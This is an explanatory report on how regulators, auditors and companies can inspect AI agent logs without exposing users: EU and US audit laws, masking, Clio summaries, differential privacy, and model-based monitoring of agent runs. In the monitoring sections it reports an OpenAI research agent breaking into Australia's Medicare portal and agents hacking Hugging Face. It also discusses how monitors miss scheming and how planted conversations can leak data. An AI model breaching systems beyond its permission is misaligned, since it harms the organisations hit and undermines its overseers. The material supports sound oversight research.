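| An auditor whom the company hires | Whatever the contract allows | Neither law gives such auditors a general right to logs |

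Market surveillance authorities can also demand source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only if tests and documents have proved insufficient. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. Police who use biometric identification on recorded footage face stricter rules. They must document each use in the police file and, on request, show the documentation to the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, except for sensitive operational data.

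The short minimum storage period weakens these powers. If an authority learns in August about a harmful decision from January, the company may already have lawfully deleted the log.

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a model developer for the documentation that the Act requires and for any further information it needs to assess compliance. This could include transcripts. For example, developers of the most capable models must track and report serious incidents, and the Commission might need to see what the model did in one of them. But Article 91 does not require developers to store transcripts before a request arrives, so the transcripts may already have been deleted, or may never have been kept if the customer had zero data retention.

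Under Article 92 the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself when the documents were insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. Such an evaluation shows how the model responds to the examiners' prompts, but finding out what an agent did with Ruth's booking or with fifty hospitals' appointments requires the logs. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

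Daniel could use the GDPR to ask the agency for the data it holds about him. He should receive his message and the record of his seat change, but the agency could withhold Ruth's medical details. A record of the two passengers and the new flight would give him the essential evidence without the whole transcript.

### What American auditors may see

Illinois is the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year if they train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including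 unredacted versions of the documents the developer must publish.

The audit clause does not mention logs, transcripts or reasoning text, so whether an auditor can insist on seeing them depends on what the audit has to establish. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the response to critical safety incidents and the risks of the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An auditor could argue that she cannot confirm the developer handled such a case properly without seeing what the model did. The developer could reply that its incident reports and test results are enough.

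An auditor who lost that argument would have little recourse. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the audit report must describe "the nature of the information reviewed", and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Unless the developer redacts that passage, outsiders can learn whether the auditor saw any logs.

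Developers may also forbid auditors from taking notes, making copies or removing materials, and may require them to read the materials on the premises. The Act permits such restrictions to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security and public safety. It does not list the privacy of the people whose words are in the materials. The restrictions could still protect their privacy, but they would also make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's reading of a transcript.

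The law also covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Daniel's seat is far below that threshold, and the travel agency has no duty to hire an auditor. Section 10 requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterwards, but it sets no storage period for activity logs. Most of a year's transcripts could therefore be gone by the time of an annual audit.

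State officials receive less detail than auditors may see. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, giving the date, the reasons it qualifies and a short description, but the Act does not require them to attach a transcript. The Act allows only officials with a "specific need to know" to see reports on a developer's internal use of its models.

California regulates AI auditors without requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The law directs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law does not require any company "to engage an IVO or to undergo a covered AI audit". The law also gives IVOs no right to see anything a company holds. Companies have a modest reason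 to volunteer, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

From January 2029, the second law, AB 1405, forbids anyone to conduct a covered audit without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must disclose any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access". An auditor who asked for logs and received only summaries would have to disclose that if the gap was material. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, so the public might never learn of the gap.

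AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. If a finding rests on transcripts, the auditor may have to store other people's correspondence for that long, even after the developer has deleted its own copy. An auditor who used one review for both states could also face conflicting requirements, because a developer covered by the Illinois law may forbid her to take away documents that California requires her to keep.

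New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, does not require an audit like the one in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended New York law with laws that require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Without a required audit, developers do not have to give an auditor access.

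OpenAI and Anthropic supported both California laws, and both want Congress to set national standards for AI audits. MLex (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as saying that federal rules should cover assessors' access to highly sensitive information. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a more specific proposal from Anthropic. An independent evaluator would receive the developer's unredacted risk report and system cards, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions, but the list does not include activity logs.

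## Can logs be studied without exposing the people in them?

Companies can learn a lot about how people use AI agents without anyone reading a transcript. They can mask personal details, have a model summarise many conversations at once, or add random noise so that no single conversation changes the results much. These techniques protect people by discarding detail that an auditor sometimes needs.

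### Masking names and numbers

A masking filter finds personal details in a text and replaces them with labels. OpenAI uses its own model, Privacy Filter, on Project Lily's conversations. The model is a classifier that labels each token, or short piece of text, using the words on both sides as context. Software then replaces each labelled stretch with its label. Ben of the software vendor Grepture lists eight kinds of detail that the filter looks for: names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, identifying web addresses, sensitive dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

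Suppose a user writes:

> I'm Karin Holm and I run the only pharmacy on the island. My assistant Jonas (555 0142) has been drinking at work since his wife left.

The masked version would look something like this:

> I'm PERSON and I run the only pharmacy on the island. My assistant PERSON (PHONE) has been drinking at work since his wife left.

The filter has caught everything it was built to detect, but anyone from the island would still recognise both people. If Karin asks about ferry times later in the conversation, a stranger could identify the island.

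On a corrected version of PII-Masking-300k, a public test set, the filter masks 98.1% of personal tokens (its recall), and 96.8% of the tokens it masks are personal (its precision). These figures come from OpenAI's model card, as relayed by the website Wyldcode. At that recall, a transcript with 40 personal tokens has about a 54% chance of keeping at least one unmasked, if the misses are independent.

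This recall figure also excludes identifying details that have no label, such as "the only pharmacy on the island", because this kind of test counts a miss only when the filter overlooks a labeled detail. OpenAI conceded this weakness to 404 Media.

The filter can perform much worse on unfamiliar text. OpenAI reports that the filter's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 54% on one kind of specialised text before a small amount of extra training raised it to 96%. The filter also works primarily in English, according to OpenAI's *Privacy Filter*, the model's documentation. Users can set it to mask more broadly, but it then removes more harmless text. OpenAI warns that the filter "is not an anonymization tool".

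Masking can also remove evidence. If Ruth and Daniel both become PERSON, a reader of Ruth's run can't tell whose seat the agent moved. Numbered labels such as PERSON 1 and PERSON 2 would solve that, but they make it easier to collect everything in the transcript about one person.

Some researchers combine masking with consent. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) studied de-identified ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people who had opted in and were paid. Only authorised team members could open the data, and two of them labelled a sample of 4,000 conversations by topic. The account holders had agreed, but people like Jonas had not. Volunteers may also differ from other users, since people with the most sensitive histories have good reason to decline.

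### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio aims to make human reading unnecessary for most research. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that turns up to millions of conversations into a list of topics with counts. It works in five steps:

1. **Extraction.** A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and other identifying details.
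2. **Clustering.** Another model converts each answer into 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups the answers that lie close together.
3. **Description.** A larger model looks at 50 answers from inside a group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. **Minimum size.** Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
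5. **Privacy check.** A model rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that reveal private information.

An analyst sees only the titles, summaries and counts, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. Clio might first describe Ruth's run as "the user asked to move a flight because of a medical appointment", then count it as one of several thousand conversations under "Change travel bookings". Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

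Clio's developers tested its accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with the 5% expected from random guessing. On a second artificial set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. People also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. Summaries of long agent runs might well have the same problem.

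To test privacy, the researchers used a model to check 5,000 real conversations. The model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the group descriptions. It had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the researchers had made the private examples by inserting invented details into harmless descriptions, and real leaks may be less obvious.

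Clio also found misuse that nobody would have noticed in a single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also found a network of accounts generating sexual role-play from an identical prompt, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and it ran Clio on the model's sessions to look for problems its testers had not anticipated.

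However, when Anthropic's safety team uses Clio, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check so that it can act against particular accounts. A small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts, and designated reviewers can read the flagged conversations. Clio's record of catching misuse is therefore weak evidence of what the fully protected version would have caught.

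### Outside researchers and coding agents

Anthropic's researchers soon used Clio for much larger studies, including one in 2025 of the economic tasks in more than four million conversations. In 2026 the company, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, let outsiders design their own studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations but no transcripts.

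METR studied conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from a period that included the release of a new model. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared these estimates with the time the work actually took. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save users more time. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

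The pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). The Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had let Anthropic train on their data. The results therefore provide little evidence about agents in hospitals and banks.

The researchers also found it hard to tell when a result was wrong. A badly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic admits that such errors "are hard to catch" because nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups practised on WildChat, a public collection of conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all results from one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected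 that the wording had made them misleading.

Anthropic gives its partners several warnings that matter for audits. A model told to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. The instructions for writing descriptions slightly favour groups that clearly describe harm, so a correct answer that lacked caveats may be described as "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories rather than these groups to measure how common a harm is.

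The tool's published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics. Nobody had validated its judgements about how the model behaved, which are the judgements an auditor would need most.

### Can someone recover a person from the summaries?

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They were asked to act as a determined outsider with access to public records, social media and capable AI models. A release would fail the test if they could use it to single out a person, link a person to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific about an individual.

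They identified no users, but they did link one group with high confidence to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic planned substantially higher minimum group sizes for future studies.

The Imperial team tried to extract information from finished summaries. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a more active attacker, who plants conversations in the data so that Clio's summaries reveal what someone else wrote. They built a local copy of Clio and added artificial medical conversations to real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the target's disease.

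When Claude models ran the copy and the data held about 1,000 conversations, the attacker confidently named the disease of 17 targets out of 100 and was right every time. An informed guess based only on what the attacker already knew was right for about a quarter of the same people. The attack became much harder with more data. It worked on 2% of targets when there were 100,000 conversations and the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one.

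It worked partly because Clio's extraction step leaves in a lot of personal information. In the local copy, the summaries by Claude's small model still contained the disease in 49% of cases, the gender in 53% and the age in 22%. The model may still have been following its instructions, which give phone numbers and addresses as examples of what to omit but don't mention illnesses. A useful summary of a medical question will also usually include the medical problem.

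Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical because an attacker would not know the study's dates in advance, and the planted text would have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, then pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people already send automated conversations to Claude on a large scale, and that giving more outside researchers access means more people will know a study's design beforehand.

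Anthropic is probably right that the attack would rarely succeed against its live system. But the Imperial team did not test this attack, so their result doesn't show whether it would work. A low average risk also would not help the 2% whose illness was revealed even among 100,000 conversations.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections rest on tests that found no leaks. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead, by limiting how much any one record can influence what a company publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, applied it to chatbot conversations at Google. They use the standard definition, under which a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

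Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here x and x′ are any two sets of logs that are identical except for one extra conversation in one of them, and E is any set of possible published results. M is partly random, so its result falls in E with some probability. The formula requires that probability to be nearly the same whether or not the extra conversation is in the logs.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small extra probability that allows for rare exceptions. If both are 0, one conversation has no effect on the results, so the results cannot depend on the logs. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, a conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 5, the limit is 148 times.

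Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Ruth's conversation is in a set of logs. Leaving δ aside, published results could raise that to at most 2.7% with an epsilon of 1, or 60% with an epsilon of 5. These limits hold whatever else the person knows about Ruth and whatever attack they use.

Urania follows the same broad steps as Clio but adds noise at several of them. It groups the conversations with a differentially private version of k-means, adds random noise to each group's size, and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the description without seeing any conversation. A name that an earlier step failed to remove can't reach the description because it isn't on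 the list.

To measure the gain in protection, Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio, whose original code is not public. They made up 100 conversations, one of them about a sensitive health matter, and ran both systems with and without that conversation. They then used a simple detector to predict from the summaries whether it had been included. The detector scored 0.58 against the Clio copy and 0.53 against Urania, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

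That is weak evidence of a practical difference. With 200 runs, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap could easily be chance. The test also used an epsilon of 21, which means that, under the formula, one conversation could make a result up to 1.3 billion times as likely. A stronger attack, such as the one in *CLIOPATRA*, would test both systems better.

The loss of detail is much easier to see. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics in the Clio copy's summaries Urania also captured. Each epsilon below is the total across all steps, including the keyword list.

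| Setting | Total epsilon | Most one conversation can multiply a result's probability (ignoring δ) | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | About 3,000 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 148 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to about 300 at the high setting. The descriptions also became vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the Clio copy filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

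A model acting as judge chose Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because they were broad and tidy. But when it scored each system's descriptions separately, both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more likely to notice the missing detail.

Urania's guarantee applies to single conversations, so a user who discusses the same illness in thirty conversations gets weaker protection. Liu and colleagues leave that problem for future work. The guarantee also doesn't protect the stored logs from thieves, courts or employees.

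Google has since used Urania on real users' image requests. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) says Google chose it partly because the method doesn't depend on a model removing every private detail. Researchers are also trying to recover some of the lost detail. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a later differentially private method, points out that most earlier work counts each attribute separately. Separate counts might show the travel agency's auditor how many bookings had two passengers and how many the assistant changed, but not how many two-passenger bookings it changed, including Daniel's.

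### Can aggregates replace reading?

Suppose the agency's assistant changes the wrong passenger's booking in 30 of 100,000 runs. If Clio put those runs in a separate group and the minimum group size was 50, it would delete the group. More likely, the runs would be hidden in a large group called "Change travel bookings", because Clio sorts conversations by what the user asked for, and all 30 requests were ordinary. An auditor could ask whether the agent had changed anything for a person who had not requested it, but she would have to suspect the fault first. Even then, the tool might withhold the count if only a few answers were yes.

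Privacy improvements can make it harder for auditors to find rare incidents. The higher minimum group sizes that Anthropic plans after the Imperial audit will also hide more of the small groups an auditor might want to see. Differential privacy has this problem by definition, so better software won't fix it. A low epsilon prevents a report from depending heavily on any single record, which rules out reporting that one agent wiped a customer's database.

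Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a harmful pattern is absent.

An outside auditor also has to trust the company that runs the tool. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic drew the samples, its model answered the questions, and its staff reviewed every group description before the researchers saw it. The staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly to avoid spreading ways around Claude's safeguards, and gave a brief reason each time. The contracts let the researchers publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

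Those are reasonable terms for research partners. But an auditor has to check the company, and a less honest company could leave out logs from a bad week or instruct its model to describe errors mildly. The auditor would receive tidy summaries either way. She could test the tool on artificial transcripts with known faults, as Tamkin and colleagues did with known topics, but that would not show whether the company had included all its real logs.

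Defenders of aggregation can reply that it was meant to show people where to look rather than replace reading. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's results as leads that need further investigation. The spam operation shows why such leads are valuable, because a reviewer who opened those conversations one at a time would have approved each of them. Similarly, when the scheduling agent moves the wrong patient's appointment at fifty hospitals, each hospital sees one odd error a month, and only a combined view would reveal the pattern.

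This argument works well for recurring faults, provided that someone holds the logs, asks the right question, and is allowed to open the transcripts when a summary looks suspicious. Anthropic's safety reviewers could open them for the spam accounts, but the researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR could not.

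## Can a model read every log and pass only the suspect ones to people?

A model can read far more logs than people can, and OpenAI already has one read nearly everything its internal coding agents do. People then open only the runs that the model flags, so they never read most records. But nobody learns what the model missed unless someone also opens records it didn't flag.

A monitoring model receives the full record of a run, including tool results and the chain of thought, along with a description of what counts as a problem. It writes a short assessment and assigns a severity. Runs above a set severity go into a queue, where a reviewer opens the transcript and decides whether the alarm was justified. Unlike Clio, which summarises groups of conversations, a monitor judges each run separately, so it can catch a fault that happens only once, such as the change to Daniel's seat.

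### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads 99.9% of this traffic and has access to everything the agent saw and did. OpenAI says it sends the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes. The remaining 0.1% comes mainly from custom or local setups that the monitoring doesn't cover yet.

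IT Brief UK reports that the system had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which members of OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an agent consistently pursues hidden aims.

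That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can read carefully. If the total was 20 million runs, one in 20,000 produced a moderate alert.

The counts are much weaker evidence of how the agents behaved. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour, so 1,000 is not the number of problems in ordinary work. The total also doesn't separate correct alerts from false alarms. The absence of top-severity alerts could mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor missed one that did.

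Even the 0.1% gap in coverage could matter. If it applies to runs, about 20,000 of the 20 million would be uncovered, twenty times the number of moderate alerts. Agents in custom setups may also behave differently from the rest.

### Precision, recall and agreement

A monitor's precision is the share of flagged records that contain a problem, and its recall is the share of all problem records that it flags. Reviewers can work out precision as they go, because they open the flagged records anyway. To measure recall, someone also has to find the problems in records the monitor did not flag.

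Suppose again that the travel agency's assistant moves the wrong passenger in 30 of 100,000 runs. A monitor flags 50 runs, and 15 of them contain the fault. Its precision is 15 out of 50, or 30%, and its recall is 15 out of 30, or 50%. It misjudges 50 runs (35 false alarms and 15 misses), so its accuracy across all runs is 99.95%. But a monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.97%. When problems are rare, an auditor can therefore infer almost nothing about a monitor's recall from its high accuracy.

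OpenAI's best evidence for its monitor is a comparison with staff reports. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and it found additional incidents. This suggests that the monitor rarely misses the kind of problem an employee would notice, but the comparison doesn't count problems that both missed. Suppose agents cause 200 problems, staff report 20, and the monitor flags those 20 and 40 others. The monitor's recall is then only 30%, even though it caught everything staff reported, because it missed 140 problems that staff also missed.

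The comparison would be a fair test of recall if employees found problems at random. Even then, the number of reports would matter, because a monitor with 86% recall would catch all of 20 randomly chosen problems about 5% of the time.

Employees don't report at random, though. They notice when an agent deletes their files or ignores a direct instruction, and a model reading the transcript will probably notice that too. Both are more likely to miss a plausible but wrong number in a long report, so the monitor's true recall is probably lower than the comparison suggests. To find out how much lower, OpenAI would need people to read a random sample of unflagged runs.

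### How well do models review transcripts?

Several research groups have compared models' verdicts on agent transcripts with people's. Many measured precision or overall agreement, because measuring recall takes much more reading.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared AI agents on a range of standard tests and studied the transcripts with Docent, a tool in which a language model searches for behaviour that the user describes. The model, GPT-5, analysed 2,184 transcripts. For each of three of their questions, the researchers checked between 31 and 49 flagged runs by hand and found that 87%, 94% and 100% had been flagged correctly.

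The question with 94% precision, whether an airline agent had chosen the right tool but given it a wrong detail, closely fits Ruth's case. Docent also found an agent that had charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a user whose budget was $1,000. The researchers said they did not measure recall because false alarms are much easier to check than missed cases in long, complex transcripts.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, using 50 tasks from a simulated airline help desk. They looked by hand for tasks with faults that could make a competent agent fail unfairly, and found 25. The table compares other readers' results with theirs.

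| Reader | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| A human team at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |

Both models missed fewer faulty tasks than the Amazon team but raised more false alarms. Their recall may be overstated, because Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after getting a first set of answers from the models, and those answers could have influenced the check. The two human teams also disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks, so the correct answer was not always obvious.

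Half of these tasks were faulty, whereas an auditor may be looking for 30 bad runs among 100,000. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks. If it made false alarms at the same rate on the agency's logs, it would flag about 48,000 harmless runs to find 28 bad ones, and people would have to read nearly half of the logs. A company can set its monitor to flag only clearer cases, but the monitor will then usually miss more bad runs.

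*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, shows how much results can vary within one project. When a model judged whether the agent had failed, it caught 54 of the 56 failures that people had identified in 100 runs. The model also checked whether the software playing the user had made a mistake, which was much rarer. It agreed with a human reader on 77 of 100 runs, but it caught only 4 of the 10 mistakes, and 17 of its 21 alerts were false. Ten mistakes are too few to estimate recall precisely, but they show that a model can agree with a human reader on 77% of runs and still miss many of the mistakes.

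Models judge logs better when they know what should have happened. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a model with grading notes that listed the agent's goals agreed closely with a human reader. Its verdicts scored between 0.84 and 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But nobody writes such notes for a real customer's request, such as changing a flight.

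The worst results come from a company's study of its own product. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People reviewed every transcript of the scripted test conversations, so the researchers could measure recall. The automated check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in a larger, overlapping batch.

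The model had detected many of the faults, and it wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125 of 220 test conversations. But it could grade the agent only on understanding the customer's intent, using the brand's tone of voice and personalising its replies. No category covered a wrong shopping cart or an order placed without proper confirmation, so 113 of the 114 notes about such faults went under "brand voice". The system also used "brand voice" for a test in which a customer said they had a dairy allergy and then told the agent to confirm the order anyway.

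None of the 125 notes led to a failed check, because the software that decided whether a conversation had passed ignored the model's grades and looked only for crashes, missing replies and breaches of a few fixed rules. The recall of zero therefore reflects how the company had connected its system, and is little evidence of how well the model reads. A company could make the same mistake with a much better model, and report in good faith that a model had read every log and found no failures.

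Zhang and colleagues also consider whether a company can correct its numbers afterwards. A standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, does this for tests with known error rates:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of sound transcripts that the monitor leaves unflagged. If a monitor flags 1% of transcripts, with a recall of 20% and a specificity of 100%, the true rate is 5%. But if it flags nothing, the formula gives zero whatever the recall is. The formula also requires a figure for recall, and to get one, people must again read unflagged transcripts.

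The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommend combining automated log analysis with human oversight and validation rather than relying on automation alone. Their guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), uses Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for building automated log scanners. Kirgis and colleagues add that the right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on the purpose. For a rare and serious event, such as an agent deleting a database, they would accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases, because people can quickly check a short list.

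### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's 30 minutes is how long a severe alert takes to reach a person. It can take much longer for the organisation an agent has harmed to hear about it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

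The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public |
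| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability |
| 24 September | The government made the incident public |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it.

OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing past training incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It began the review after its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a US technology company, in July. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told ITPro, in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, that it had been looking for misaligned activity. OpenAI didn't specify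 in that statement whether a model or a person first picked out this run, but people could not have searched billions of runs without software.

OpenAI has since used AI to continue the search. By early October it was searching 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than $500,000 a day and had notified over 100 organisations, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

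The 99.9% coverage that OpenAI reported in March was for coding agents. The Medicare agent was answering research questions in an internal evaluation, so we can infer little from that figure about whether anyone was monitoring the agent. Auditors should ask which traffic a company included when it calculated its monitoring coverage.

The review also depended on old logs. If OpenAI had deleted its evaluation logs after 30 days, the June records would have been gone by mid-July, weeks before the security team recorded the incident. Investigators can use software to reread old logs whenever they think of a new question, but only if the company has kept them.

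Faster monitoring would not have shortened the second delay, between discovery and notice, which OpenAI told ITPro it spent "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. He promised that OpenAI would give notice immediately in future and monitor new models more during training.

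### Is a conversation less exposed if only a machine reads it?

Yes, and this protects most people's privacy. A human reviewer may recognise a neighbour or tell a friend about Daniel's divorce, and a monitoring model won't do either. If people open only one run in 20,000, almost everyone's logs go unread by humans, at least for this purpose. That is better than having contractors read ordinary conversations in search of faults.

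The company still has to store the text for anyone to review it later. Under zero data retention, a reviewer who received an alert would have no transcript to open unless the customer had kept one. Under the GDPR, automated reading also needs a lawful purpose, just as human reading does.

Monitoring also creates new records. Ruth's hospital letter is one text among millions until the monitor reads her run. A database might then list her session number with the note "agent opened medical correspondence, moderate severity". Anyone who gets that database can quickly find the sensitive conversations. If the note quotes the letter, the company also has to delete the note when it deletes the transcript.

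Screening by a model greatly reduces the number of people whose text a human reads, but people in flagged conversations lose about as much privacy as they would without it. The reviewer may need the whole transcript, since many of the faults in the coffee agent's conversations showed only when a reader compared several turns. Opting out may not prevent this review, since Anthropic's opt-out does not cover flagged conversations.

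Many of the transcripts that a monitor passes to reviewers will contain no fault. At a precision of 30%, seven out of ten will contain none. False alarms are also unlikely to fall evenly across users. A monitor that looks for dangerous medical advice will flag the transcripts of nurses and people with serious illnesses more often than those of people who book flights.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising transcripts and letting only independent evaluators read them. They also required their models to cite evidence from the transcript for each verdict, and a company could use such citations to limit what reviewers see at first. For Ruth's run, the reviewer could start with the line that lists two passengers and the final answer that mentions one, with the names replaced by numbered labels. Those two lines would confirm the fault without the reviewer having to open Daniel's email. If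 the monitor had rated a run harmless, a reviewer checking it would have no cited lines to start from and would probably have to read all of it.

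## Does need-to-know access suit audit work?

Need-to-know access suits an investigation in which someone already knows which record to open, as with Daniel's complaint. It works poorly for an audit that looks for unreported faults, because the auditor has to justify opening a record before she knows what is in it. American hospitals have worked under a need-to-know rule for more than twenty years. More recently, a US court gave newspapers every conversation in a sample of ChatGPT logs, rather than only those that matched a search.

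### How the controls work

Suppose Daniel complains to the travel agency on Friday and Tomás, an engineer, gets the ticket. Under a strict form of need-to-know access, this is what would happen:

1. Tomás's role allows him to request runs of the booking assistant. Staff in marketing can't make the request at all.
2. He states a purpose, "find out why the second passenger moved", and gives the ticket number and booking code. Only one run matches.
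3. A colleague from another team checks that the request fits the ticket and approves it. If he had asked for everything Ruth typed that year, she should have refused.
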